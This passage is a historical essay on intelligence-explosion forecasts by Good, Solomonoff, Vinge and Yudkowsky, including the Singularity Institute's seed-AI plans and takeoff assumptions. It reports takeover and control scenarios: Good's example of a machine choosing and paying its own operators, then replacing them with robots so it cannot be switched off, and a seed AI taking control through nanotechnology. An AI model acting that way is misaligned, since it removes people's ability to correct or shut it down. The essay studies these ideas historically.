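| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help or practice in the real world | Rapidly and by itself, possibly without either |
| When can self-improvement take off? | When the AI is near human intelligence | Before the AI has general intelligence at all |
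| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| How much change must its friendliness survive? | Minor changes to its mind and outlook | Drastic changes to both |
| How much power does it have? | It works within the world economy and needs human cooperation | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Yes, by pulling the plug on the first version | No, so the first version must contain no irrecoverable error |

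In the futurist's column, people help with the changes, have months to notice a problem, and can switch the AI off if they find one. The designer of Friendly AI can't rely on any of this. A method that keeps an AI friendly under the harder assumptions should also work under the easier ones, just as a minivan can drive over a bridge designed for tanks. But a method that depends on programmers reviewing every change, which might work under the easier assumptions, would be useless if the AI made thousands of changes overnight.

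Yudkowsky sketched a safeguard of this kind, which he called "controlled ascent". A counter tracks the AI's improvements to itself. After 50,000 improvements with no programmer watching, the AI starts to treat further long-term growth as slightly undesirable and calls the programmers. At 51,000, it treats growth as highly undesirable and goes into stasis until they arrive. A programmer has reason to install this counter if they think 50,000 unsupervised improvements could happen and would be dangerous, even if they think it unlikely.

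Yudkowsky applied the idea even to a case in which he put the chance of a takeoff close to zero. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was an early AI system made of rules of thumb that could modify one another, including the rules that did the modifying. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat took a "real (albeit tiny)" risk when he first switched it on, because nobody had run such a system before. He compared this with the fear during the Manhattan Project that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People had reportedly put the probability at three in a million, and physicists still wrote a paper to show by calculation that it couldn't happen. Eurisko disturbed him because, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk.

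### A 0.1 per cent scenario

Yudkowsky's other argument for preparing for extreme cases was about stakes. An AI that controls traffic has the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians in its hands. An AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions of people and humanity's entire future. Yudkowsky wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of the powerful AI should count as much as a 100 per cent chance of the traffic controller. With round figures of 6 billion and 6 million lives, the sum is:

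0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000 = 1 × 6,000,000

He said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, someone who would decide by such sums alone. But he thought the calculation showed, qualitatively if not quantitatively, that people deciding what to prepare for should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities.

A designer who reasons like this may never be able to stop, because there is always a worse case with enormous stakes and a tiny probability. Yudkowsky recognised that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve. For example, if the first system to take off were stupid enough, he wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training could keep it friendly through the changes. He still favoured overdesign where it took little extra effort. He predicted that AI would at first run on ordinary machines with several similar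 processors, but he thought it fair to require, as a design assumption, that the method also work on irregular, error-prone chips.

Yudkowsky used the 0.1 per cent figure to show how stakes and probabilities trade off, not to estimate the chance of a hard takeoff. His argument would work just as well if he thought the real chance was 90 per cent. So section 2.2, taken alone, is compatible with his thinking a hard takeoff very unlikely and wanting to prepare for one anyway.

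### "Actually the most likely scenario"

Section 2.3 conflicts with that. Yudkowsky wrote there that he pictured an extremely powerful AI emerging from an ultrarapid takeoff. He acknowledged that this was the conservative assumption and the outcome with the highest stakes, but he also pictured it because he thought it was "actually the most likely scenario". His "default" scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology and other extreme technologies as fast as the physical steps allow.

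He attributed the "default" scenario to "the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement", which is a claim about how the world works, not just a convenient assumption for the discussion. Nor does the default match the conservative assumption in a second table, in section 2.2. There he classed a single, monolithic AI as the nonconservative case, and many diverse AIs as the conservative one, possibly millions, any one of which could severely damage humanity if it turned out unfriendly. If he had chosen his default out of caution, it would have contained many AIs. The best explanation for the single AI in his default is that he expected there to be only one.

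In June 2001, then, Yudkowsky was forecasting a hard, local takeoff through recursive self-improvement. He wrote the sentence to say that he meant more than engineering caution.

It is less clear how confident Yudkowsky was, since he gave no percentage and "most likely" could mean a probability below half. He was more confident about the broader claim that self-modifying AI would come first. He wrote that humanity's destiny "will very probably fall into the hands of a self-modifying AI", because he considered such an AI the easiest path to minds beyond the human level.

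Yudkowsky also didn't give a date. He wrote that nobody knew how much computing power AI would take, and that it probably depended on how clever the researchers were. He imagined the intelligence needed to create AI as a line, far above human levels at the time but slowly falling as computers improved, and the best AI projects as a row of peaks below it. Somebody creates AI when the line falls far enough to touch the highest peak. This picture has no years in it, so it can't be right or wrong about when AI should have arrived.

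### How the book does on the other tests

A writer's commitment to do the work suggests a plan as well as a forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute's "stated goal" was to deliberately create a seed AI, and he expected to be the lead researcher when coding began.

*Creating Friendly AI* had a mixed audience. Yudkowsky asked academics and futurists for comments, and he drew its list of frequently asked questions from years of discussion on mailing lists. Many of these questions were about AIs' motives, such as whether they would be selfish or would decide to "bliss out" instead of doing anything useful. He mostly referred readers to *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, his other long text of that year, for the argument that a takeoff would happen. So self-improvement in *Creating Friendly AI* was largely a premise, and not mainly a way to win over doubters.

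Yudkowsky did use another extreme scenario as an illustration. In the "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and makes it impossible to kill or harm anyone without their consent. He called the discussion technically a side issue, but included it because the more power an AI has, the easier it is to see which qualities it needs. He also thought that a Friendly superintelligence would probably create something like it, and he seems to have seen no tension between using the scenario as an illustration and making that prediction.

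Some of Yudkowsky's conclusions could hold even if self-improvement failed. He thought the world would still change in unpredictable ways if progress mysteriously halted just after AI became slightly more intelligent than humans, a step he considered as large as the one from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He also described how Friendly AI would be useful if AIs stayed near the human level and held ordinary jobs. For instance, one that worked in nanotechnology could help enthusiastically with defences and refuse to develop weapons. But he described the AI's potential for nearly absolute physical power as a direct consequence of the maximum speed of self-improvement, so that conclusion would be in doubt.

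The book also describes other routes to superhuman AI. In its opening pages, Yudkowsky listed self-improvement as one of several reasons AI might quickly go far beyond the human level, along with the ability to add computing hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. In a footnote he added that an AI of roughly human ability running on a nanocomputer would already be a superintelligence. He thought that with vast computing power any good hacker might be able to create AI, and that with still more someone might do it by accident. Much of the argument that AI could far outpace humans therefore holds without seed AI. That fits a lower-bound argument, though he clearly thought seed AI was the easiest route.

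So all four uses occur in one book, and the forecast alone doesn't explain why self-improvement takes up so much of it. Yudkowsky was writing about how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself, so he could hardly avoid discussing self-improvement, however likely he thought it was. The later defence by Soares and Bensinger is about what he mainly wanted self-improvement to show. His 2001 forecast can't settle that, and it can't establish what he expected in 2008 or 2013.

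A forecast of takeoff is also different from a forecast of disaster. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that even after he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure", and he likened himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. Yet in the 2001 book he wrote that he expected everything to go wrong simultaneously. He wrote this "in my capacity as a professional paranoid", and in the same answer he hoped to win cleanly, without coming near the limits of the first safety margins. His "expect" expressed an engineer's attitude to risk, though out of context it would look like a prediction of catastrophe.

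## What Good, Solomonoff and Vinge predicted

The idea behind Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast was at least forty years old by then. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for Yudkowsky's own Singularity Institute, listed Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky, Solomonoff and Vinge among those who had already discussed an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser, under his forum name lukeprog (2012), also compiled a timeline for LessWrong in *AI Risk & Opportunity* and concluded that the ideas had changed gradually over many decades as people passed them on. The early writers disagreed about what would grow explosively and whether a machine had to redesign itself for that to happen.

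John von Neumann came close to the idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, when he discussed automata that build other automata. He said that an automaton below a critical size could only produce something simpler than itself, while one above it could produce automata more complex and more capable than itself, and the process could "become explosive". This is the same kind of threshold as a *k* of 1 in Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison. But von Neumann was describing what automata can do in principle. He gave no date or speed and didn't mention intelligence, so his account was neither a forecast of powerful AI nor an illustration of it.

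Turing forecast in 1951 that machines would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. According to lukeprog, Turing based this on ways that computers might learn, whereas Good's argument was about machines that design machines.

### Good's dates

Good wrote in a 1959 report for IBM that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed the year would be 1978, "for what it is worth".

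He reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, with only about a million of those years in human form. So he thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

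Good expected science to explode at this stage, and in a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed. He brought up self-improvement in the narrow sense only because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting such a machine improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger."

Good also considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a ceiling. Machines would then be wonderfully useful for retrieving information, and would translate languages and write mostly uninspired poetry, but the main hope of an explosion in science would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that there was no ceiling, so he expected machines to cause the explosion.

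Good's famous paper followed soon afterwards. According to a footnote quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and Good finished the first draft that April. In it he also forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This is compatible with his earlier guess, since a person whose best single guess is 1978 may still be only moderately confident about 2000. Both are clearly forecasts, and no such machine appeared by either date. The 1978 guess was wrong, but the failure of the second forecast counts less against his judgement, because "more probable than not" could mean 55 per cent.

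### Forty pages on the brain

Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He said that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value covers pages 33 to 37. He spent most of the paper trying to provide that understanding, in sections on communication, meaning, recall and groups of brain cells (pages 37 to 78).

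The psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections and so form "cell assemblies". Good modified this idea into a theory of "subassemblies", which he hoped would make the brain somewhat less mysterious. He believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that his theory would partly explain its behavior.

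Good used the intelligence explosion mainly to explain why the machine was worth building. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes Good's reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, and he said Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion.

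In Good's account, people get from human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones by doubling their spending. Ultraintelligent machines then design all the later ones, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a neural network, so the rise of deep learning supports his view of how powerful AI would arrive, though his dates were too early.

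### From survival to extinction

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, repeated that an ultraintelligent machine was likely within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage quoted by lukeprog, he argued that the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them, even if the chance of getting the machine soon was small. Like Yudkowsky's 0.1 per cent scenario, this argument rests on the size of the stakes, so it would hold even for someone who disagreed with Good about the date.

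The same paper explains why people might not be able to switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. In this example, the machine gains power through advice that people accept, without having to improve itself.

In 1982 Good considered whether people had to solve the problems of ethics before they could design an ethical machine. He thought they might instead build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve those problems. Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI took the opposite approach, because he wanted the AI's goals to be correct before it began improving itself rapidly.

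Barrat found a short autobiography that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it aloud. In it, Good recalled his paper's opening sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over and that people were lemmings.

In 1998, Good still expected machines to take over, but he had changed his view of whether this would save people or destroy them. His former assistant told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and Barrat calls the note a U-turn. The change was smaller than it looks, because Good had written in a 1959 report that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Barrat traces the birth of the idea to talks in 1962, three years after that report.

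### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, set out a series of milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The last was a machine many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. Another, which he called a critical point, was a program that could usefully work on improving itself. He noted that nobody had reached it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Lenat had not got Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

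Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which would probably take 2 to 25 years to develop, though he allowed for anything from 1 to 50. He thought a self-improving program and a machine that could read English might follow within another five or ten years. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics would come a few years after that, and about ten years later there would be enough copies to match the world's computer scientists.

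From there he used equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community alone counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation says that the community grows faster when computing is cheap. According to the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is large. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that the price of computing halves every four years if *c* stays at 1. If machines double the community, the price halves every two years. Together the equations give:

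dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once *c* is large, this is close to the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so *c* becomes infinite by a fixed date. Solomonoff called that date the "infinity point".

He supposed that people would spend $10 million a year at a time when machines equal to the whole human community cost $100 million, so *R* is 0.1. The following table solves his equations for that case, and compares the result with what happens if artificial researchers do nothing to speed up the fall in prices:

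| Size of the research community | Years, with the feedback | Years, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| Infinite | about 11 | never |

The feedback hardly matters for the first five years but makes an enormous difference after that. By Solomonoff's figures, *c* becomes infinite after 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01 and after 4.6 years if *R* is 1, so spending a hundred times as much brings the date forward by only about 17 years.

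To estimate when the eleven years would begin, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. The eleven years would begin then and end at the infinity point in about 2036.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that people would discover the technologies needed to keep prices falling. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In an afterthought, he said brain-like hardware might cost 3 to 10 times his estimate, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years at the rate he assumed prices would halve. But he thought he might also have overestimated the size of machine needed to match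 the human community, since the parts of one large machine can share ideas much more fully than separate scientists can. The two errors might cancel out.

This is a forecast, since it gives ranges and uses the words "very likely", although it depends on many assumptions. But the individual machines in the equations never become more intelligent. They make computing cheaper, and people use the savings to buy more machines. The self-improving program is a milestone along the way, and the calculation would be the same without it.

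### Vinge's four routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. As of 2026, the period he gave has not ended, but "surprised" is a vague measure of his confidence.

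Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear:

- Computers might "wake up" and be more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same.
- People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

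Vinge argued that the number of routes to superhuman intelligence was a reason to be confident that one of them would work. He thought it very likely that enhancing people would be much easier than building an AI from scratch, since the hardest problems had already been solved in human minds. The projects he suggested included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He also thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

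None of these routes requires a program that rewrites itself, so a reader could reject seed AI and still accept Vinge's dates. In his account, self-improvement becomes important only after superhuman minds exist. He saw no reason why they wouldn't create still more intelligent minds, on an even shorter time scale. He called this runaway the essence of the singularity, and wondered what the world would be like a month or two afterwards, "or a day or two". But he admitted that he could rely only on analogies. The runaway was part of his forecast, and enhanced humans could start it as well as machines could.

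Vinge also described how his forecast might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but no runaway growth in intelligence. An author who only wanted to illustrate the power of AI would have had little reason to describe what would show he was wrong.

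The word "singularity" had also changed its meaning by then. Vinge quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

Yudkowsky's seed AI, which was to start improving itself well below the human level, differed from what Good, Solomonoff and Vinge predicted. Good wanted people to build and educate a machine at least as capable as themselves before it designed anything, and Vinge's runaway started with minds already beyond the human level. Solomonoff expected a self-improving program to come before human-level AI, but relied on a general theory of problem solving to get that far. Trained networks that reach human ability without rewriting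 themselves do not contradict the central claims of Good and Vinge, whatever they imply about seed AI.

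## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a seed AI, 2000 to 2006

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building the kind of machine that Good and Vinge had only forecast. Yudkowsky, then about twenty, described fourteen stages of technology that would lead from a new programming language to a superhuman AI, and he proposed an institute to carry them out. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. By April 2001 he had marked much of the plan as obsolete because he thought he had found a quicker way, but he kept it as a fallback.

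### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky thought the plan was urgent because of nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom. He believed that governments would turn it into weapons, which would kill everyone unless someone intervened. He thought a superhuman AI had the best chance of preventing this, so it had to be built before nanotechnology was.

To see how much time there was, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others arrived earlier. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He considered uploading too far behind nanotechnology to catch up, but AI was only ten years behind, and he thought money and effort could speed it up fairly easily. He therefore set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and said 2005 would be better.

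He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than predicting it. He also wrote that the target date, 2010, was the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies rather than the most likely date, so it is a mistake to quote it as his forecast. The nearest thing to a forecast was 2020, which assumed that nobody followed his plan.

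Someone who plans this way doesn't have to expect success. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with two imaginary actions. The first has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the singularity. The second has a 20 per cent chance of war and a 45 per cent chance of the singularity. If a singularity is worth 1, a war −1 and anything else 0, the first action scores 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the second 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes a singularity less likely. He concluded that an action should be judged by how far it shifts the probabilities, however high or low they are to begin with.

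### From Flare to a compiler that understands itself

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he wanted to create an industry. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies would extend it because it made programming cheaper. The institute would eventually build its seed AI from the results. He had worked out these stages backwards, starting from the seed AI and asking what would have to exist just before it.

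The early stages of the plan included a programming language called Flare. It would store programs and data in XML, a text format that allows labels on any item, so that people and other programs could attach notes to any part of a program. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes a more confident foreword from 2001, in which Flare's developers said they expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

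Aicore, the AI itself, would provide general reasoning, and programmers would add modules for particular subjects. Yudkowsky wanted each module to give the AI four abilities, which he called representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. For example, a module for a company's cash flow might let the AI represent payments as data, notice that one was unusually large, understand how it affected the company's goals, and invent a better schedule. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies in one subject could soon look for them in another.

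The first version of Aicore, nicknamed Chrystalyn, would not be able to alter its own design or learn new subjects independently. Programmers would write down what it should notice. In a later version, copies of the AI around the world would exchange useful rules through a shared pool. Yudkowsky worried that his plan might run into diminishing returns, with the pool yielding all its easy gains in the first two days and nothing interesting afterwards.

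By his account, the plan became exciting with the self-optimising compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen, another singularity enthusiast. An AI that understood Flare programs could learn to translate other languages into Flare, and Flare into machine code. Once it could read machine code as easily as the original source code, it could understand every part of its own program and rewrite itself to run faster.

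Unlike an ordinary compiler, this one would have some understanding of what each piece of code was for, but Yudkowsky didn't expect it to set off an intelligence explosion. He thought it would produce a "superbly optimized design" with perhaps a few new tricks, but would still be unable to do scientific research. He believed the AI needed creativity as well as the ability to rewrite itself.

### The codic cortex and Eurisko

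Yudkowsky started with software because he thought source code was AI's natural domain. People have a large area of the brain, the visual cortex, that picks out shapes and objects without conscious effort, but they have nothing similar for source code and must work through it piece by piece. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who fills in a picture one pixel at a time. An AI could have a module, which he called a "codic cortex", that perceived the structure of a program as directly as people see a face.

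If he was right, an AI could be very good at programming while still much less intelligent than a human in other ways. It could therefore begin to improve itself early, as a seed AI has to. The same ability would make it worth paying for, since he believed information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States.

The argument gives more reason to think that an AI might write excellent code than that it could redesign its own mind. A codic cortex would help it see what a piece of code does, but to become more intelligent, it would also have to know which changes make a mind think better. Yudkowsky's low expectations for the self-optimising compiler suggest that he saw this difference between understanding code and understanding minds.

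His precedent was Eurisko, Lenat's program of self-modifying rules of thumb. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI", because it had done things no human had done in fields from games to computer chip design. He also considered it the only real attempt at an artificial mind, which comforted him because it meant that AI did not have a long history of failure at the task he had chosen.

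Eurisko alone is not much evidence, though, and outsiders couldn't examine it because its source code wasn't available. Solomonoff had noted in 1985 that Lenat had not got it to devise good rules of thumb for itself, which is the ability a seed AI most needs. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his 2002 theory of what a mind consists of, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Eurisko's results were controversial and might be mildly exaggerated, but he still called them unprecedented. He guessed that other researchers hadn't reused its methods because the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

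### Elisson and the jump past human level

The plan ended with a seed AI called Elisson. Its programmers would explain every part of it, from the low-level code to their reasons for choosing the design, in a form it could understand and change. They would give it the goal of thinking better, which Yudkowsky defined as getting better at representing, predicting and manipulating reality.

He argued that a massive search through all possible designs could in theory find a better mind, so a self-modifying mind that understood such searches should be able to find one in practice. This step is weak, because a chess player can understand exactly how to search every possible game and still be unable to finish the search. Elisson would need a good sense of which designs to try, and it isn't obvious that understanding how searching works would provide that.

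Yudkowsky expected the breakthrough to come when a version of Elisson rewrote itself much more creatively and then reached the limits of its hardware. The institute might already have a powerful enough computer. If not, it would quietly spend a couple of million dollars to rent the best available one for a few days. If that was still too slow, the researchers would go back to work and try again when someone built a better machine.

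He thought the AI would then be very unlikely to stop at about the human level. As an AI approached human intelligence, he reasoned, it would become a much better programmer, just as modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals. It would use this skill to make itself more intelligent, which would make it a better programmer still. Evolution had no such loop, so even if human intelligence had reached a plateau, there was no particular reason to expect an AI to level off in the same place.

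He forecast a fast transition from an AI considerably less intelligent than humans to one considerably more intelligent, and described a stall at human level as "a low-probability event". He called the forecast a guesstimate and introduced it with the words "I hope and pray", so he was open about wanting it to be true.

He expected that once the AI was in charge, it would develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or at most a couple of weeks. It would work in a small laboratory with a microscope that can move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Tiny machines would then spread across the world and disable the world's nuclear weapons.

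The plan forecast a fast takeoff, although its target dates were not forecasts. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to quickly become far more intelligent than humans if the institute could build it at all. The plan depended on that rapid improvement, because an AI no more intelligent than its programmers couldn't be relied on to prevent a war. If the AI stalled, he wrote, the institute would probably have to announce it to the public "and hope for the best".

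He had thought about what to do if nanotechnology came first. One idea was to have a cruder seed AI ready for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, so that computing power could make up for its lack of intelligence. He also considered enlarging human brains with tiny devices and sending survivors into space. These were emergency measures, and some of them didn't require an AI to improve itself, but he clearly ranked the seed AI first.

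### What newcomers should hear

Yudkowsky wrote that *The Plan to Singularity* was not for beginners. He assumed that his readers already knew what a singularity was and why they should want one, and he invited such readers to join a mailing list. He discussed self-improvement because he wanted their help building an AI that would improve itself, not to persuade them that AI could outpace humans.

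He also advised on how to write for everyone else. He divided texts about the singularity into three steps. People would come across the first in magazines or on television, and the most interested would go on to the second and third. He put his own plan in the third step. He recommended that first-step articles for readers who weren't used to such ideas mention AI and nanotechnology but leave out the positive feedback through which intelligence increases itself, because he feared that hearing too much about the future at once would frighten people and create opposition.

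Yudkowsky advised keeping the feedback loop out of introductory articles, which counts against the illustration reading, at least for 2000. He would hardly have done so if he had stressed self-improvement chiefly to help doubters see how powerful AI could become. He made an exception for writers who needed to startle readers in a small space. They could ask what happens when computing speed doubles every two years and computer-based AIs are doing the research. He found this line "fairly effective", so he knew that self-improvement could also work as an illustration.

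### What the seed had to contain

The design for Elisson was in a separate text, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky first published in 1998 and then rewrote. In a mailing-list message of 18 May 2000 headed "SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", Yudkowsky (2000) announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", though he had finished only some of the text's sections. The text became *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001.

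This theory made the original plan obsolete. Yudkowsky now thought that his better understanding of seed AI might allow the institute to build one with far fewer resources, and possibly without an AI industry. The institute dropped the idea of open-source development and planned to have a private research team design the seed AI in three stages.

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence does not come from any single principle. He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple process behind everything a mind does, as physicists find one equation behind many phenomena. A mind, he thought, is more like a body, in which specialised organs depend on each other. He described it on five levels:

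- Code, which in a human corresponds to the workings of neurons.
- Sensory modalities, such as vision, which process information about the world.
- Concepts, which the mind abstracts from experience.
- Thoughts, which combine concepts.
- Deliberation, in which one thought leads to another in order to solve a problem.

He used the eye to explain what an AI would have to reproduce. If the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depended on a separate gene, and only 20 per cent of people had each gene, the chance of being born with a complete eye would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A system with many interdependent parts can work reliably in a species only if nearly everyone has all the parts. So he thought AI researchers should study the enormous amount of machinery that all human minds share, and focus much less on what makes one person cleverer than another.

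Most of this machinery evolved for other purposes before general intelligence appeared, because evolution can't plan ahead. Human designers can, so Yudkowsky proposed that they start with primitive versions of all the necessary parts, already designed to work together as a "complete but imbecilic mind". Any intelligence this mind had, however slight, would help build the rest of it. The AI would therefore begin redesigning itself long before it reached human level, and would progress from a primitive general intelligence to a complex one.

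He regarded neural networks as "generically" but not generally intelligent. Researchers could train them on any problem with enough small steps towards a solution, given the available computing power. He thought they might help in the early stages of a seed AI but could not replace a complete design.

These texts only partly fit Soares and Bensinger's later description of seed AI as small, clean and well-understood. Yudkowsky wanted its makers to understand it, but in 1999 he expected it to take a tremendous amount of original programming, and in 2002 he warned that the problem of AI was always harder and deeper than it looked. His seed AI would not have been a short program, though it could still have been small compared with a network of many billions of numbers.

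### Where the date of 2008 came from

As Yudkowsky became more confident in his theory, he expected AI sooner. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of his mailing list, recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and wondered why. Yudkowsky replied on 17 January, saying mainly that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a group of ordinary computers linked together. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computers to build one.

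He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that neurons fire so slowly that the brain needs vast numbers of them working in parallel to do what a faster machine could do in a short series of steps, and that even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power on a processor that slow. He added that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent.

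His last reason was that he had changed the question. He had been asking how ridiculous it was to imagine himself collecting a state pension, and now he asked how soon he would need to do something to get it done before the singularity. This planning question encourages early dates, because someone who wants to finish a task in time should allow for having less time than he expects.

The message was still a forecast. Yudkowsky said his range went up to 2020, and that 2025 was so far beyond the expected singularity that Fehlinger could "go ahead and rely on it". No singularity had occurred by the end of 2025, so this very confident forecast was wrong.

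The Singularity Institute gave similar dates in 2001. In a passage that Garfinkel quotes, it expected its "final stage AI" to reach "transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that a date outside the range seemed unlikely.

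Garfinkel counts the institute's estimate as a clear failure and as a reason to be wary of Yudkowsky's confidence today. In the discussion that followed, a defender objected that these were the opinions of a very young man who had since rejected them. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This is a good reason not to attribute the old dates to him now, but it doesn't change what he expected at the time.

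### From building an AI to making one safe

The Flare foreword that Garfinkel quotes describes the institute's mission as creating "a true Artificial Intelligence" far ahead of its time. In the original plan, Yudkowsky estimated that the institute would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. He wanted donations to build a self-improving AI and to win support for it.

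In about 2005, the institute was still looking for people to build a seed AI. In *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, which Garfinkel dates to that year at the latest, Yudkowsky wrote that he now had a considerably deeper theory than the one in *Levels of Organization*. He said it would save time and might allow a few brilliant programmers to do a task that he had thought in 1999 would need an industry. The institute had not shown that any of its designs could work.

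Over the same period Yudkowsky became much more worried about the goals such an AI would have. In 1999 he already wanted later versions of Aicore to have carefully designed goals and almost all the precautions a real AI would need. But the disaster he feared then was nanotechnological war, and he wrote that he didn't think there was room to be picky about the kind of singularity that occurred. In 2001 he made the AI's goals a subject in their own right in *Creating Friendly AI*.

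According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's main criticism when he later wrote about his mistakes from before 2003 was that the early plans did not account for how difficult and important it was to make an AI's goals safe. Once he believed that a carelessly built AI could itself be the catastrophe, finishing first was no longer enough. The institute would have to solve the safety problem before running a seed AI, so safety research became more urgent than writing the program.

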